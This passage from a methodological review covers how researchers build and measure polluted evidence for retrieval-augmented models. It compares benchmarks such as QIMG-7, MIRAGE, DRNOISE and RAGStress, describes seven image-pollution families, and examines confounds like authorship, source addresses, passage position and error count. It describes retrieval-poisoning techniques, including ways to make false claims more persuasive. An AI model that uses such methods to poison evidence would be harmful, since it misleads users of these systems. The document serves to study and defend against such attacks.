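| *DRNOISE* | One false document added | GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| Yigit-Sert | All three passages replaced with new text | GPT-4o | Errors on questions the model got right unaided | 37.8% | 56.8% |

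On a scale of 100, the changes are 49, 66 and 19 points. The model, the task and the measure vary from row to row along with the construction, so these figures don't show that adding a false document does the most damage or that purpose-written passages do the least.

The 19-point figure, for instance, covers only the 74 questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without retrieval, so little of the change can come from losing the benefit of the clean passages. GPT-4o also answered 37.8 percent of these questions incorrectly when given the clean passages, which left fewer correct answers for the false passages to overturn.

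The 66-point figure depends heavily on how hard the true records are to find. *DRNOISE* also tested GPT-5.4 with all the true records for a task placed directly in its input, so that it did not have to search for them. The model solved all 100 tasks this way, and 91 when the false document was added. When it had to search, the same document cut its score from 81 to 12, a loss of 69 points rather than 9.

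*MIRAGE* contains a better comparison of replacement and addition, although Eletter and colleagues do not present it as one. In one of their baselines, the model receives the clean passages and all their polluted rewrites together. The scores below are for ordinary RAG without any defence, on the paper's 0-to-100 measure of factual claims. GPT-5 mini is a newer small model from OpenAI.

| Model and dataset | Clean passages only | Rewrites added to clean passages | Half of passages replaced | All passages replaced |
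|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, LongFact | 89.8 | 70.9 | 58.2 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, FAVA | 87.4 | 63.9 | 55.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, LongFact | 89.9 | 62.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, FAVA | 82.2 | 69.0 | 54.1 | 36.5 |

In every row, adding the rewrites does 8 to 15 points less harm than replacing half of the passages, even though half of the text is false in both cases. With the questions, model and measure held constant, this order of harm is the opposite of the one in the earlier table.

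The obvious explanation for the gap is that adding polluted passages leaves every true statement available, while replacing half of the passages may remove some facts altogether. The gap could also arise because the combined set has 40 passages and the mixed set only 20, or because the combined set includes both versions of every passage, which may make contradictions easier to notice. Researchers could separate these effects by adding 20 accurate passages to the mixed set, to equalize the amount of text, and measuring how much of the gap closed.

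### What to freeze and what to hide

Whichever construction researchers choose, the comparison between clean and polluted text holds only if the following stay the same in both conditions.

- The underlying evidence. Search results change from day to day, so a clean run in March and a polluted run in June could start from different pages. Saving the results once prevents this.
- The prompt and the model's settings. A warning about unreliable sources that appeared only in the polluted condition would hide part of the harm.
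- The number of passages and the way they are ordered. Yigit-Sert shuffled each set with a fixed random seed, which keeps the false passages in a mixed set from always coming first and lets other researchers reproduce the order.

Yang and colleagues keep the search system fixed rather than the retrieved passages. They store the clean and corrupted versions of every document in one index and use a filter to search one version at a time, with the same retriever, prompt and limit of five documents. The search runs again under each condition, so a corrupted document can rank differently from its original. The clean documents are generated from the questions and answers of a multiple-choice exam, so both versions are at least machine-written.

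Researchers also have to keep their own labels and notes out of the model's input. In *MIRAGE*, each rewrite comes with its family and an explanation of the error, which Eletter and colleagues use only for checking. QIMG-7 keeps such labels out of its prompts too. Labels can also leak through file names. A name like "false_summary_12" would reveal that the document is false, so the *DRNOISE* researchers replaced their document names with neutral codes before building the search index.

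The answer prompt in QIMG-7 still gives the model a small hint that the evidence may be polluted, because it includes the instruction "Do not mention hidden labels like polluted or clean." The instruction doesn't identify the false passages, and it appears in every regime, so it can't by itself create a difference between clean and polluted text. But if the hint makes the model more careful, the measured drop is smaller than it would be for a user who gave no such hint.

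## How are polluted images made, and how much harm do they do?

Eletter and colleagues find a clean image for each question in QIMG-7 by using the question as the search query, collecting up to five candidates and choosing one. Pollution can then change either the image's pixels or its metadata (title, caption and source page).

### The seven image families

The table applies each family to an invented photograph of the fictional Harrow Point Lighthouse, which opened in 1874.

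| Family | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caption flip | The caption only | The same photograph, captioned "Harrow Point Lighthouse, opened in 1894" |
| Entity swap | The image's address, which now leads to a picture from another question | A photograph of a violinist |
| Semantic entity rewrite | Pixels: an object, place or attribute in the scene | The lighthouse stands beside a desert road |
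| FigStep-style typography | Pixels: a false claim printed on the picture | The photograph with "Built in 1894" across it |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels: a small area meant to steer a model towards a false concept | The photograph with an odd coloured square in one corner |
| Image blend | Pixels: parts of another question's picture mixed in | A faint violinist over the lighthouse |
| Neural style transfer | Pixels: the texture and colours of another picture | The lighthouse in the brushstrokes of a painting |

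Eletter and colleagues group entity swap with caption flip because neither involves editing a picture, but an entity swap still replaces the entire image the model receives.

The families also differ in whether they add false information. A flipped caption and a printed claim put a falsehood into words, and a semantic rewrite can show a building in the wrong place. A blend, a patch or a change of style may add nothing that a reader could check, since redrawing a picture of a lighthouse in brushstrokes, for example, doesn't imply a different opening year.

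Another problem with the adversarial patch is that Eletter and colleagues designed it to work on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and then showed the patched images to other models. The check they list for this family confirms that the patched image exists and that the intended false concept is recorded, but not that GPT-4o mini detects that concept.

### Which components see the picture

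The answering model receives pixels only when it writes the multimodal answer, and only if the image file loads. The judging model receives the clean image's metadata but no pixels. The routing methods that choose between answers don't receive pixels either, so an edited image can affect their choice only through the multimodal answer.

The judge cannot see the images, which probably reduces the measured value of a clean image. For example, if an answer says that the lighthouse has red stripes, and the photograph shows them but no passage or caption mentions them, the judge cannot check the claim and may mark it as unsupported. The score therefore gives little credit for details that appear only in the picture, so losing those details to pollution lowers it little. A polluted picture can still lower the score if the model repeats a false claim that contradicts the clean passages.

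### Two text states and eight image states

QIMG-7 pairs each of two text states with each of eight image states, giving 16 regimes. With this factorial design, researchers can measure the separate effects of text and image and test whether one changes the effect of the other.

S(text, image) is the average support score for a combination of text and image. When the image is "polluted", the score is averaged over the seven families. Positive numbers are losses.

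text effect = S(clean, clean) − S(polluted, clean)

image effect = S(clean, clean) − S(clean, polluted)

interaction = [S(clean, clean) − S(polluted, clean)] − [S(clean, polluted) − S(polluted, polluted)]

The interaction is the loss from false text with a clean image minus the loss from false text with a polluted image. The numbers below are for GPT-4o mini's multimodal answers.

| | Clean image | Polluted image | Loss from polluting the image |
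|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.904 | 0.908 | −0.004 |
| Polluted text | 0.479 | 0.491 | −0.012 |
| Loss from polluting the text | 0.425 | 0.417 | Interaction: 0.008 |

Eletter and colleagues report a text effect of 0.424 and an image effect of −0.005, subtracting before they round. They do not publish the interaction, but calculating it from their averages gives about 0.01, which is very small compared with the text effect.

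If a false picture made a false passage more convincing, the text would do more damage with a polluted image and the interaction would be negative. This is unlikely to happen in QIMG-7 because separate prompts produce the false text and the false images. In the Versailles example, the text names Lyon and the caption names Berlin. An attacker who made the two agree, as in the Tokyo Disneyland illustration, might produce an interaction that QIMG-7 cannot detect.

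Eletter and colleagues also give scores for each family combined with polluted text. The last column compares each score with 0.479, the score for polluted text and a clean image.

| Image family | Score with polluted text | Change from clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Caption flip | 0.466 | −0.013 |
| Entity swap | 0.469 | −0.010 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.476 | −0.003 |
| Neural style transfer | 0.481 | +0.002 |
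| Semantic entity rewrite | 0.505 | +0.026 |
| FigStep-style typography | 0.507 | +0.028 |
| Image blend | 0.536 | +0.057 |

No family lowers the score by more than 0.013, and the largest change is an improvement. Random variation between answers can be as large as these differences, so the order of the families isn't reliable. An earlier development test on LongFact shows how such variation can be mistaken for an effect of the image. With polluted text, multimodal answers fell from 0.700 with a clean image to 0.640 with a false claim printed on it. Text-only answers, which the model writes without seeing any image, fell further between the same two conditions, from 0.620 to 0.510.

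The presence of an image may matter more than its accuracy. With polluted text, the average score is 0.430 for text-only answers, 0.479 when the model also gets a clean image, and 0.491 when it gets a polluted one. The polluted image raises the average at least as much as the clean one, so true information in the image can't explain the gain. An image that conflicts with the passages may make the model more cautious. The judge gives 0.25 to an answer labeled uncertain and 0 to an unsupported one, so more hedging would raise the average. Counting the hedged answers in each condition would test this.

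### Why the image effect is so small

Polluted images can mislead a model even when the text is clean. One published example asks for a short biography of William Post. The text was in the clean condition, but most of the passages were about other subjects. The image contained a printed claim that Post invented the microwave oven and died at 85 in New York City. GPT-4o mini repeated the claim, and the judge scored its answer 0. The image could do this much damage because the passages contained so little to contradict it.

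Such cases seem to be uncommon in QIMG-7. Its questions come from datasets written for text, and the passages usually suffice to answer them. With clean text, text-only answers average 0.920, while answers that also use a clean image average 0.904. Since the clean image brings no measurable benefit, a polluted one can lower the score only by misleading the model, and it would have to outweigh five text passages to do so.

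Eletter and colleagues also had a model answer LongFact questions from an image alone, and report that it did surprisingly well. They suggest that the model was mostly answering from memory, which is plausible because GPT-4o mini averages 0.959 on LongFact with no evidence. A good score with an image therefore doesn't show that the image helped. A more useful experiment would compare clean and polluted images without any passages, so that the model's memory was the only other source of information.

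### How many polluted images contain a falsehood?

Some images in the polluted condition may contain nothing false, which could also explain a small effect. Two members of the QIMG-7 team checked 56 polluted images, eight from each family. Each recorded whether the image was on topic, whether the pollution introduced an incorrect fact, and whether a typical reader would find the image believable as evidence.

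| Property | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| Contains a flipped fact | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| Visually plausible | 66.1% | 66.1% |

So between 18 and 27 percent of the images did not clearly contain a false fact. These images received the label "polluted" but not the treatment that the label implies. If they have no effect on the answers, they pull the average towards zero:

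measured effect = share of images with a flipped fact × effect of those images

Suppose images with a flipped fact lower the score by 0.10. The measured loss is then 0.073 if they make up 73 percent of the polluted condition, and 0.082 if they make up 82 percent.

The measured loss shrinks further if an image must also look plausible to do harm. By the first annotator's figures, somewhere between 39 and 66 percent of images both contain a flipped fact and look plausible. At the low end, a true loss of 0.10 would appear as about 0.04.

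Even so, dilution cannot account for the whole result. The measured image effect is −0.005, which stays close to zero when divided by 0.73, or even by 0.39. Dilution might make a loss of one or two hundredths too small to distinguish from random variation, but not a loss as large as the one from polluted text. Dilution also matters only if the effective images do harm, and the answers from clean text show little sign of that.

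The audit is rough. The annotators saw the name of each image's family, which may have helped them find the intended falsehood. They agreed fairly well on flipped facts overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for entity swap (0.43) and neural style transfer (0.39), although eight images per family is too few to conclude much. People would understandably struggle to decide whether a change of style has made a picture false.

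### Out-of-context photographs

Polluted images do more damage when the task is about an image. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*, studied systems that detect genuine photographs with misleading captions. In one example, a photograph of the tennis player Tim Henman has a caption about politicians campaigning in Oldham. To check the caption, a system uses the photograph to search the web for related text, and the caption to search for related images.

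Yan and colleagues polluted both the text and image evidence. GPT-4 wrote texts that described the main person or thing in the caption, or that supported or refuted the caption. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, made variations of the claim's photograph with different camera angles and backgrounds. The researchers added these items to the clean evidence and tested three specialised detectors and GPT-4o.

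The results below are for 7,264 test claims from NewsCLIPpings, a dataset whose false claims pair photographs with captions from other news events. Losses are in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy with clean evidence | Loss from polluted text | Loss from polluted images | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | 84.28% | 9.16 | 2.17 | 12.50 |
| RED-DOT | 84.98% | 9.42 | 5.13 | 11.23 |
| SNIFFER | 88.85% | 10.30 | 6.60 | 12.43 |
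| GPT-4o | 87.27% | 8.25 | 4.79 | 9.55 |

Polluted text does more harm than polluted images here too, but the images still have a clear effect. The gap is smaller on VERITE, a set of 662 claims from fact-checking websites, where polluted images lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.9 points and polluted text lowered it by 10.1.

For three of the four systems in the table, the loss from polluting both kinds of evidence is 3 to 5 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The simplest explanation for this interaction is that the errors overlap. If false text has already led a system to misjudge a claim, a false image can't add another error on that claim. For the fourth system, CCN, the combined loss is about one point larger than the sum.

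The generated pictures probably do harm by seeming to confirm the claim. When a photograph is miscaptioned, a search with the caption should return pictures of other people and places, and this mismatch is a clue that the caption is wrong. Variations of the claim's own photograph weaken that clue. In the Henman example, with both text and images polluted, SNIFFER's output cited as support that the visual evidence and the photograph both showed a man in a suit talking to another man, and SNIFFER wrongly accepted the claim.

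Two things make the size of these losses hard to interpret. Adding the polluted images doubled the evidence from about nine images per claim to about eighteen, so some of the loss may come from having more to sort through. Adding nine genuine images instead would show how much. The polluted items were also not necessarily false. For instance, GPT-4 wrote some texts to refute the caption, which could help a system if the caption was wrong.

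Yan and colleagues also showed ten polluted examples to 20 people, who identified 74 percent of the generated images as machine-made but only 30 percent of the generated texts. Text may therefore do more harm partly because its flaws are harder to see. After reading the polluted evidence, the participants reversed about 42 percent of the judgments they had initially got right.

In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues changed the photograph in the claim itself, using an image generator to make new versions of news photographs that kept the general meaning. GPT-4o mini's accuracy at separating real from misleading news fell from 83.3 to 64.4 percent. Most of the new errors were real stories that it called fake, and the share of real stories it recognised fell from 75.6 to 35.7 percent. The same model's answers hardly changed when the images in QIMG-7 did.

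However, the new photographs also changed which web pages an image search returned, so a system that used retrieved evidence could lose accuracy because the evidence was worse as well as because it misread the picture. This means the effect isn't purely an image effect in the QIMG-7 sense. The researchers also wanted the photographs to preserve the meaning of the originals, so the pictures weren't meant to be false.

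### When text and image disagree

Other researchers give a model a text and an image that support different answers, and record which answer it gives. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired pictures with contradictory captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models to report what either the picture or the caption showed. Models often favoured one kind of input even when asked about the other, and different models favoured different kinds.

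The preference also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) made either the text or the image harder to read and measured how far each model moved towards the other source. In one setting, the image showed an arithmetic problem and the text gave a different problem. Five of six small open models moved further towards the image when the text was hard to read than towards the text when the image was hard to read.

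In the other setting, a chart and a written report gave different answers to the same question. Across these 229 conflicts, all six models moved further when the chart became hard to read. Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, behaved the same way on the charts. Replacing the charts with pictures of tables did not reverse the result, so the effect doesn't depend on bars and axes. But the two settings differ in several other ways, and Ghosh and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

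A formula from Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, helps explain why results vary so much. For each conflict, they measure a model's preference s as the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the image's answer. A positive s favours the text. They then model it as

s = π₀ + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V

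Here π₀ is the model's preference when it sees neither source. The shifts in that preference when the model sees only the text or only the image are e_T and e_V, and β_T and β_V are the weights on those shifts when it sees both.

Barua and colleagues tested this on 2,765 conflicts with four small open models. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then predicted preferences on new examples with both degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variation for three of the models and 69 percent for the fourth. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other barely improved the predictions.

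With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. This is expected, because the text's answer is written out, while the model has to work out the image's answer. Two of the models still gave images more weight than text. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, weighted text about two thirds as heavily as images on a set of real-world scenes. But the text evidence there was 2.88 times as strong, so text contributed nearly twice as much to the answer. On scanned documents, where the text was 1.44 times as strong, the two contributions were almost equal.

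A model can therefore follow text without a general bias towards it. The formula would predict a small image effect in QIMG-7 whenever the picture provides little evidence about the answer. A photograph of a lighthouse contains almost no evidence of its opening year, so e_V is close to zero and even a heavy weight on images makes little difference. This is an extrapolation, since Barua and colleagues compared two short candidate answers and QIMG-7 asks for several sentences.

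### Questions that need the image

To measure the harm a false image can do, researchers need questions that a model cannot answer without the image. *CrossModalQA*, by Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), is a possible starting point. It contains 1,863 questions based on Wikipedia articles and images, and automatic checks aim to keep only questions that require both text and image. In one type of question, the text identifies something and its picture shows the answer, such as a colour or shape. The benchmark does not include matched false images, so researchers would have to add them.

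Suppose the passages identify Harrow Point as the only lighthouse designed by a certain engineer, and the question asks for the colour of that engineer's lighthouse door. The photograph shows a red door, and no passage mentions it. A paired test would need four conditions:

1. The question alone. A correct answer would suggest that the model remembers the colour or guessed it.
2. The question and the clean passages. The model should still fail, which confirms that the text does not contain the answer.
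3. The question, the passages and the clean photograph. The model should now succeed, which shows that it can read the relevant detail.
4. The question, the passages and the same photograph with a green door. The drop from the third condition is the image effect.

If the model answers "green" in the fourth condition, it has adopted the planted answer. If it answers "I don't know", the picture no longer helps it, but it has not repeated the falsehood. QIMG-7 cannot distinguish these outcomes because most of its images do not suggest a specific false answer to the question. The judge in the new test would also need the correct answer, "red", either from a reference answer or from the clean picture.

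The first condition is necessary even for questions that seem to depend on a picture. Cai and colleagues found that retrieval systems could do worse than a model answering without evidence, so the model must have answered some of the questions from memory or by guessing. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on conflicts between kinds of input, limits this problem by using scenarios in which the model's stored knowledge does not contradict the evidence.

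The charts that Ghosh and colleagues used could also be adapted to test polluted images, because a reader needs the chart to find the original value. Each chart currently comes with a report that supports a different answer, and the model is instructed to favour neither source. Researchers could remove the conflicting value from the report and change the value in the chart. Any drop in accuracy would then come from the image, and nothing in the text would correct it.

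## What besides truth can differ between clean and polluted evidence?

Rewriting a passage to make it false also changes who wrote it, how it reads and often how well it fits the passages around it. Pairing does not remove the effects of these changes. Some exaggerate the harm of pollution and others hide part of it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Machine-written text

In QIMG-7 and *MIRAGE*, the clean passages are web snippets as Google Search returned them, while GPT-4o mini wrote every polluted passage. The measured harm is too large if models are more likely to accept machine-written text than ordinary web text, and too small if the machine-written style makes them less likely to accept it.

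Much of the evidence for a preference comes from tasks where a model chooses between two texts. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) asked models to recommend one paper for a literature review, choosing between human-written and machine-written abstracts. The models generally favoured the machine-written abstracts, though only slightly when GPT-3.5 had written them.

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tests a setup closer to RAG, in which models receive a retrieved passage and a machine-generated one that support different answers. The models favoured the generated passage whether the other came from a dense retriever, BM25 or human labelling. But a passage's completeness and its similarity to the question also influenced the choice, so part of the preference may not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

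Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, separated authorship from content more carefully. They took 2,391 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and retrieved five Wikipedia documents for each, ensuring that at least one contained the answer. They then compared the original documents with 13 versions that changed only their form. In two of these, a language model (Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B) paraphrased every paragraph. The researchers also measured "answer retention", or whether a document that contained the answer still supports it after the transformation.

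Retention was the main influence on accuracy across the four answering models. When retention was high, wording and length had little effect, and the models showed no preference for machine-written versions. Ross and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that the accuracy of the content, not its authorship, mattered in fact-centred RAG.

This is the better guide to QIMG-7, because Ross and colleagues transformed all five documents together, just as QIMG-7 falsifies all five passages. The model doesn't choose between human and machine text in either case. It can in *MIRAGE*'s mixed sets, which put ten web snippets beside ten rewrites, so a preference for generated text could inflate the harm there.

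A model might also favour text that it wrote itself. In QIMG-7, GPT-4o mini wrote the false passages and is also the main answering model. Eletter and colleagues also tested other models. When the text was polluted, the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that wrote none of the passages, fell by 0.558, compared with 0.418 for GPT-4o mini. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

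Search programs can also rank human-written and machine-written text differently. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that retrievers trained on examples of relevant passages favoured machine-written text in nearly every combination of model and dataset. The machine-written passages were often shorter, but the finding held after the researchers lengthened them. In one case, the training reduced a clear preference for human text to almost none in a dense retriever called Contriever. By contrast, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that retrievers that match words, such as BM25, favour human-written documents for human queries and machine-written documents for queries that a model has rephrased.

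These preferences can't affect QIMG-7 or *MIRAGE*, because the search finishes before GPT-4o mini rewrites anything. They matter when researchers add machine-written fakes to a searchable collection, as Pan and colleagues did. A retriever that ranks such fakes higher would return more of them, and the system would do worse for a reason unrelated to whether they are false.

### Separating rewriting from falsehood

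A third version of each passage controls for authorship. The model that writes the false version also rewrites the true one, following the same instructions on length and tone but keeping every fact. Here are the three versions for the fictional Harrow Point Lighthouse.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean passage | "Harrow Point Lighthouse opened in 1874 and guided ships into the bay until 1931. A storm broke its lamp in 1902, but the keeper lit a replacement the next night." |
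| Fact-preserving rewrite | "Opened in 1874, Harrow Point Lighthouse guided ships into the bay until 1931. When a storm broke its lamp in 1902, the keeper lit a replacement the following night." |
| Polluted rewrite | "Opened in 1894, Harrow Point Lighthouse guided ships into the bay until 1931. When a storm broke its lamp in 1902, the keeper lit a replacement the following night." |

The clean passage and the fact-preserving rewrite contain the same facts in different words. The two rewrites have the same words except for the year. If C, R and P are the average scores with the clean passages, the fact-preserving rewrites and the polluted rewrites, the drop splits into two parts:

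C − P = (C − R) + (R − P)

The first bracket is the effect of rewriting and the second is the effect of falsehood. An ordinary paired test reports only C − P, which is 0.40 in all three of these invented cases:

| Case | C | R | P | Effect of rewriting | Effect of falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting does almost nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Rewriting loses useful facts | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
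| Rewriting makes the text easier to use | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The ordinary test overstates the effect of falsehood in the second case and understates it in the third, because there the false passages are clearer than the originals, which offsets part of the damage.

Researchers should make the polluted version by editing the fact-preserving rewrite. If they generate both separately from the original, the wording will differ at random, and one may drop a fact that the other keeps. They should also check the rewrite against the original fact by fact. The results on answer retention show why, since a paraphrase that accidentally dropped the opening year would look like evidence against machine-written text.

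The split's weakness is that it assumes rewriting affects true and false text equally. If a fluent machine style makes false claims more convincing but does nothing for true ones, R will equal C and the whole drop will count as an effect of falsehood. Detecting this requires a fourth version, a false passage written by a person. Pan and colleagues compared false passages written by people and by machines and found the human ones no more harmful, but they tested models that are now old.

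RAGStress, which tests models on multiple-choice exam questions, has something close to a fact-preserving control. In its relevance poisoning condition, Claude 3 Haiku appends two or three off-topic sentences to a document and leaves the right answer in place. In its contradiction injection condition, Claude 3 Haiku appends a statement that a different answer is right. Both conditions add machine-written text to an otherwise intact document, but only contradiction injection adds a falsehood about the answer.

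| Percentage of questions correct | Clean documents | Off-topic addition | False addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 94.0 | 31.7 |

In RAGStress, adding machine-written sentences lowers the two models' scores by 1.2 and 4.6 points, while adding false ones lowers them by 48.4 and 66.9. The extra text therefore explains very little of the drop.

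This comparison depends on whether relevance poisoning leaves the answer in the document, and Yang and colleagues describe this in two ways. In their main text, they say it replaces a document's content with filler, but in an appendix they say it adds off-topic sentences and preserves the answer. The scores fit the appendix, because Llama 3.1 8B answers only 42.3 percent of the questions correctly without retrieval and could hardly reach 94.0 percent if the poisoning had removed the answers.

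### Agreement among passages

Accurate pages about a lighthouse will usually agree on when it opened, but passages falsified one at a time may give different dates, and the disagreement can reveal the pollution.

This happened with the Versailles question in QIMG-7. In one defence that Eletter and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini inspects the evidence before answering. It rejected the polluted text, citing conflicting information about the palace's location and historical significance. Disagreement isn't a perfect sign of pollution, though, because a related defence rejected text from the clean condition on a question about the Bartimaeus novels when the passages gave conflicting titles.

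Falsifying each passage independently probably makes the measured harm too small. A model that detects the conflict between passages can follow its instructions and report uncertainty. Even if it misses the conflict, each false claim may appear only once, with no other passage to support it, whereas a disinformation campaign would repeat the same claim in every passage. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the *MIRAGE* defence may treat misinformation repeated across sources as trustworthy.

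Researchers can keep the false claim consistent across passages by choosing it before any rewriting starts. In the lighthouse example, they would instruct the rewriting model in every call to change 1874 to 1894 and leave everything else alone. A program would then check that 1874 no longer appears in any passage or title. To measure the effect of this consistency, researchers could compare these passages with a second set that has the same number of errors but a different wrong year in each passage. A shared false claim would also let them measure how often a model adopts the false answer.

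Passages rarely disagree with each other in RAGStress, because each corruption condition contains one document per exam question and most of the five retrieved documents concern other questions. Contradiction injection puts the conflict inside a single document, which then supports both the right answer and a wrong one. Four of the five models scored 4.5 to 14.6 points higher with these documents than with factual corruption, in which only the wrong answer appears. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.2 points lower. Some models may have detected the conflict and answered more cautiously, or they may have benefited from still having the right answer available.

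### Titles and web addresses

The answering model in QIMG-7 receives web addresses along with the passages, so it may be more likely to accept a false passage with a Wikipedia address than the same text from an unknown site. But if only the false passages lose their addresses, the missing address marks them as false, and the test may underestimate the harm from pollution.

Eletter and colleagues do not say in either paper what address a polluted passage has. The rewriting model does not return one, so a program could have copied the original address back afterwards or left the field empty.

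The results of the *MIRAGE* defence suggest that many addresses went missing. The defence breaks the passages into claims and removes those that fit badly with the rest. It then lets the model use the evidence only if two conditions hold:

- The remaining claims come from at least two web domains. A passage with no address counts as coming from a domain called "unknown".
- Contradictions make up no more than 98 percent of the links between claims, where each link is either a contradiction or a case of support.

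Eletter and colleagues report that 87.2 percent of clean sets passed and that no fully polluted set did. The domain condition seems to have done most of the blocking. Switching it off lowered the score with fully polluted evidence by 26.5 percent, compared with only 4.9 percent for the contradiction condition.

That is odd, because falsifying a passage should not change which site it came from. In a sample of 30 questions, the polluted sets still had about 41 claims each after the removals, drawn from as many as 20 passages. So many claims seem unlikely to come from a single domain so consistently unless the passages had lost their addresses and all counted as "unknown". This is an inference from summary figures, and anyone with the released files could check it. If it is right, the defence was partly detecting missing addresses. QIMG-7 may have the same flaw, since it appears to use the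 same rewrites.

To prevent this, researchers should give the clean and polluted versions of a passage the same title and address. They can then repeat the comparison with titles and addresses hidden in both conditions. If polluted evidence lowers accuracy more when titles and addresses are shown, a reputable source makes false text more harmful.

### Directness, length and the number of errors

The false documents in *DRNOISE* state their answers more directly than the true ones, which makes the effect of falsehood look larger than it is. Researchers can remove this difference by adding an equally direct true document or by writing a false one whose answer has to be inferred.

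Yang and colleagues closely match how directly clean and polluted documents state their answers. Every RAGStress document follows a template with the sentence "According to established knowledge in [subject], the correct answer is", followed by an option. Factual corruption keeps this wording but changes the option. The clean version also marks the right option with an asterisk, and Yang and colleagues don't say what happens to it in the corrupted version. This could matter, because the false document still points to the true answer if the asterisk stays where it was, and the two versions differ in format if it disappears.

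In *MIRAGE*, Eletter and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini not to answer the question directly when it wrote a false passage. The prompt printed for QIMG-7 has no such instruction.

The polluted version can be longer or shorter than the clean one. In *AI-AI Bias*, the machine-written abstracts ran to two or three times the length of the human ones unless the researchers asked for a word count. In the retrieval experiments described above, the machine-written passages were often shorter. A longer false passage gives the model more false material to repeat, while a shorter one may leave out true facts that would have helped. *MIRAGE* limits how much of a passage GPT-4o mini may change, and the two versions differ in length by no more than three words in the four pairs printed in the paper. But Eletter and colleagues chose those pairs as illustrations and don't give average lengths for all 15,320.

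Repeating passages is a useful way to control for length. Ross and colleagues gave models either one or five copies of the document containing the answer. Five copies are five times as long but contain no new information, so any difference in accuracy comes from length and repetition. In a pollution test, researchers could repeat the true passages until they matched the false ones in length.

The amount of detail can also differ. A fabricated passage contains invented names and figures, and specific text may influence a model's answer more than vague text does. The true passage added as a control should therefore be equally specific. For example, if the fabricated passage mentions an inquiry that never took place, the control passage should mention one that did.

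It is harder to predict which way the number of errors will bias the result. A passage with five errors contains more false statements that a model could repeat than a passage with one, but it is also easier to recognise as wrong. Both effects could occur in QIMG-7, whose prompt requires at least two altered facts and sets no upper limit. Researchers could make versions of the same rewrite with one, two and four errors and plot the score against the number of errors.

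### Position and relevance

Position matters most when the evidence is mixed. If a model relies more on what it reads first, the test will exaggerate the influence of false passages when they tend to come first, and may understate it when they tend to come last. Shuffling with a fixed seed prevents a systematic pattern, but with only ten or twenty passages per question, chance can still put the false ones where they have more influence.

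A stronger control uses two mixed sets of passages for each question. For example, the first set could have false versions of the odd-numbered passages, and the second could have false versions of the even-numbered ones. Each passage keeps its position in both sets and appears once in true form and once in false form. Averaging the two scores removes any advantage that comes from which positions or which passages are false.

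When every passage is false, putting each rewrite in its original's position is enough to control for position. Ross and colleagues did this. For 39 percent of their questions, the search had missed the page with the answer, so they inserted that page in fifth place. This might have made the questions harder, but it couldn't give any version of the documents an advantage, because the page was in the same place in all 14.

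Rewriting a passage can change its relevance, even without a new search. The new version may drift so far from the question that it no longer helps answer it. The score then falls because information is missing, which makes falsehood look more harmful than it is. Falsehood can also look less harmful than it is, when the error concerns something the question doesn't ask about. If the question is when the lighthouse opened, a passage with the wrong date for the storm counts as polluted but should do little damage.

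RAGStress shows how much this second case can matter. In the numeric typo condition, Claude 3 Haiku changes a number in the right answer but leaves the option's letter correct, and scoring depends only on the letter. The typos lower the five models' scores by 3.5 to 10.0 points, while factual corruption, which changes the letter, lowers them by 25.0 to 71.4. A model can copy the letter and get full marks without detecting the wrong number, so the smaller drop doesn't show that models handle wrong numbers well.

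If the search does run again, the edit can affect which passages come back. In one RAGStress condition, all 13 versions of each document are in the same index. Clean versions are about 8 percent of the index but about 21 percent of what the retriever returns, so the corruption evidently made documents match the questions less well. In a live system, this would protect the model from some of the pollution, and a test with fixed passages would not measure that protection.

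Both problems have fairly simple controls. Researchers can score the clean and false versions with the same retriever and check that the scores are close. They can also label each error by whether it affects the answer and report the drop separately for questions whose errors do.

### Can a classifier spot the polluted passages?

Researchers can't list every possible difference in advance, so they also need a general check. They can train a classifier to tell original texts from edited ones, as in the 2019 work on counterfactual edits. The classifier should see only the evidence, not the question, and its accuracy should be close to chance.

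The check could work as follows:

1. Divide the questions into two groups. Keep all the passages for a question, clean and polluted, in the same group.
2. Train a simple classifier on the first group, using features such as length, punctuation and common words.
3. Test it on the second group, where half the passages are clean and chance is 50 percent.
4. Look at which features it relies on, correct those differences and repeat.

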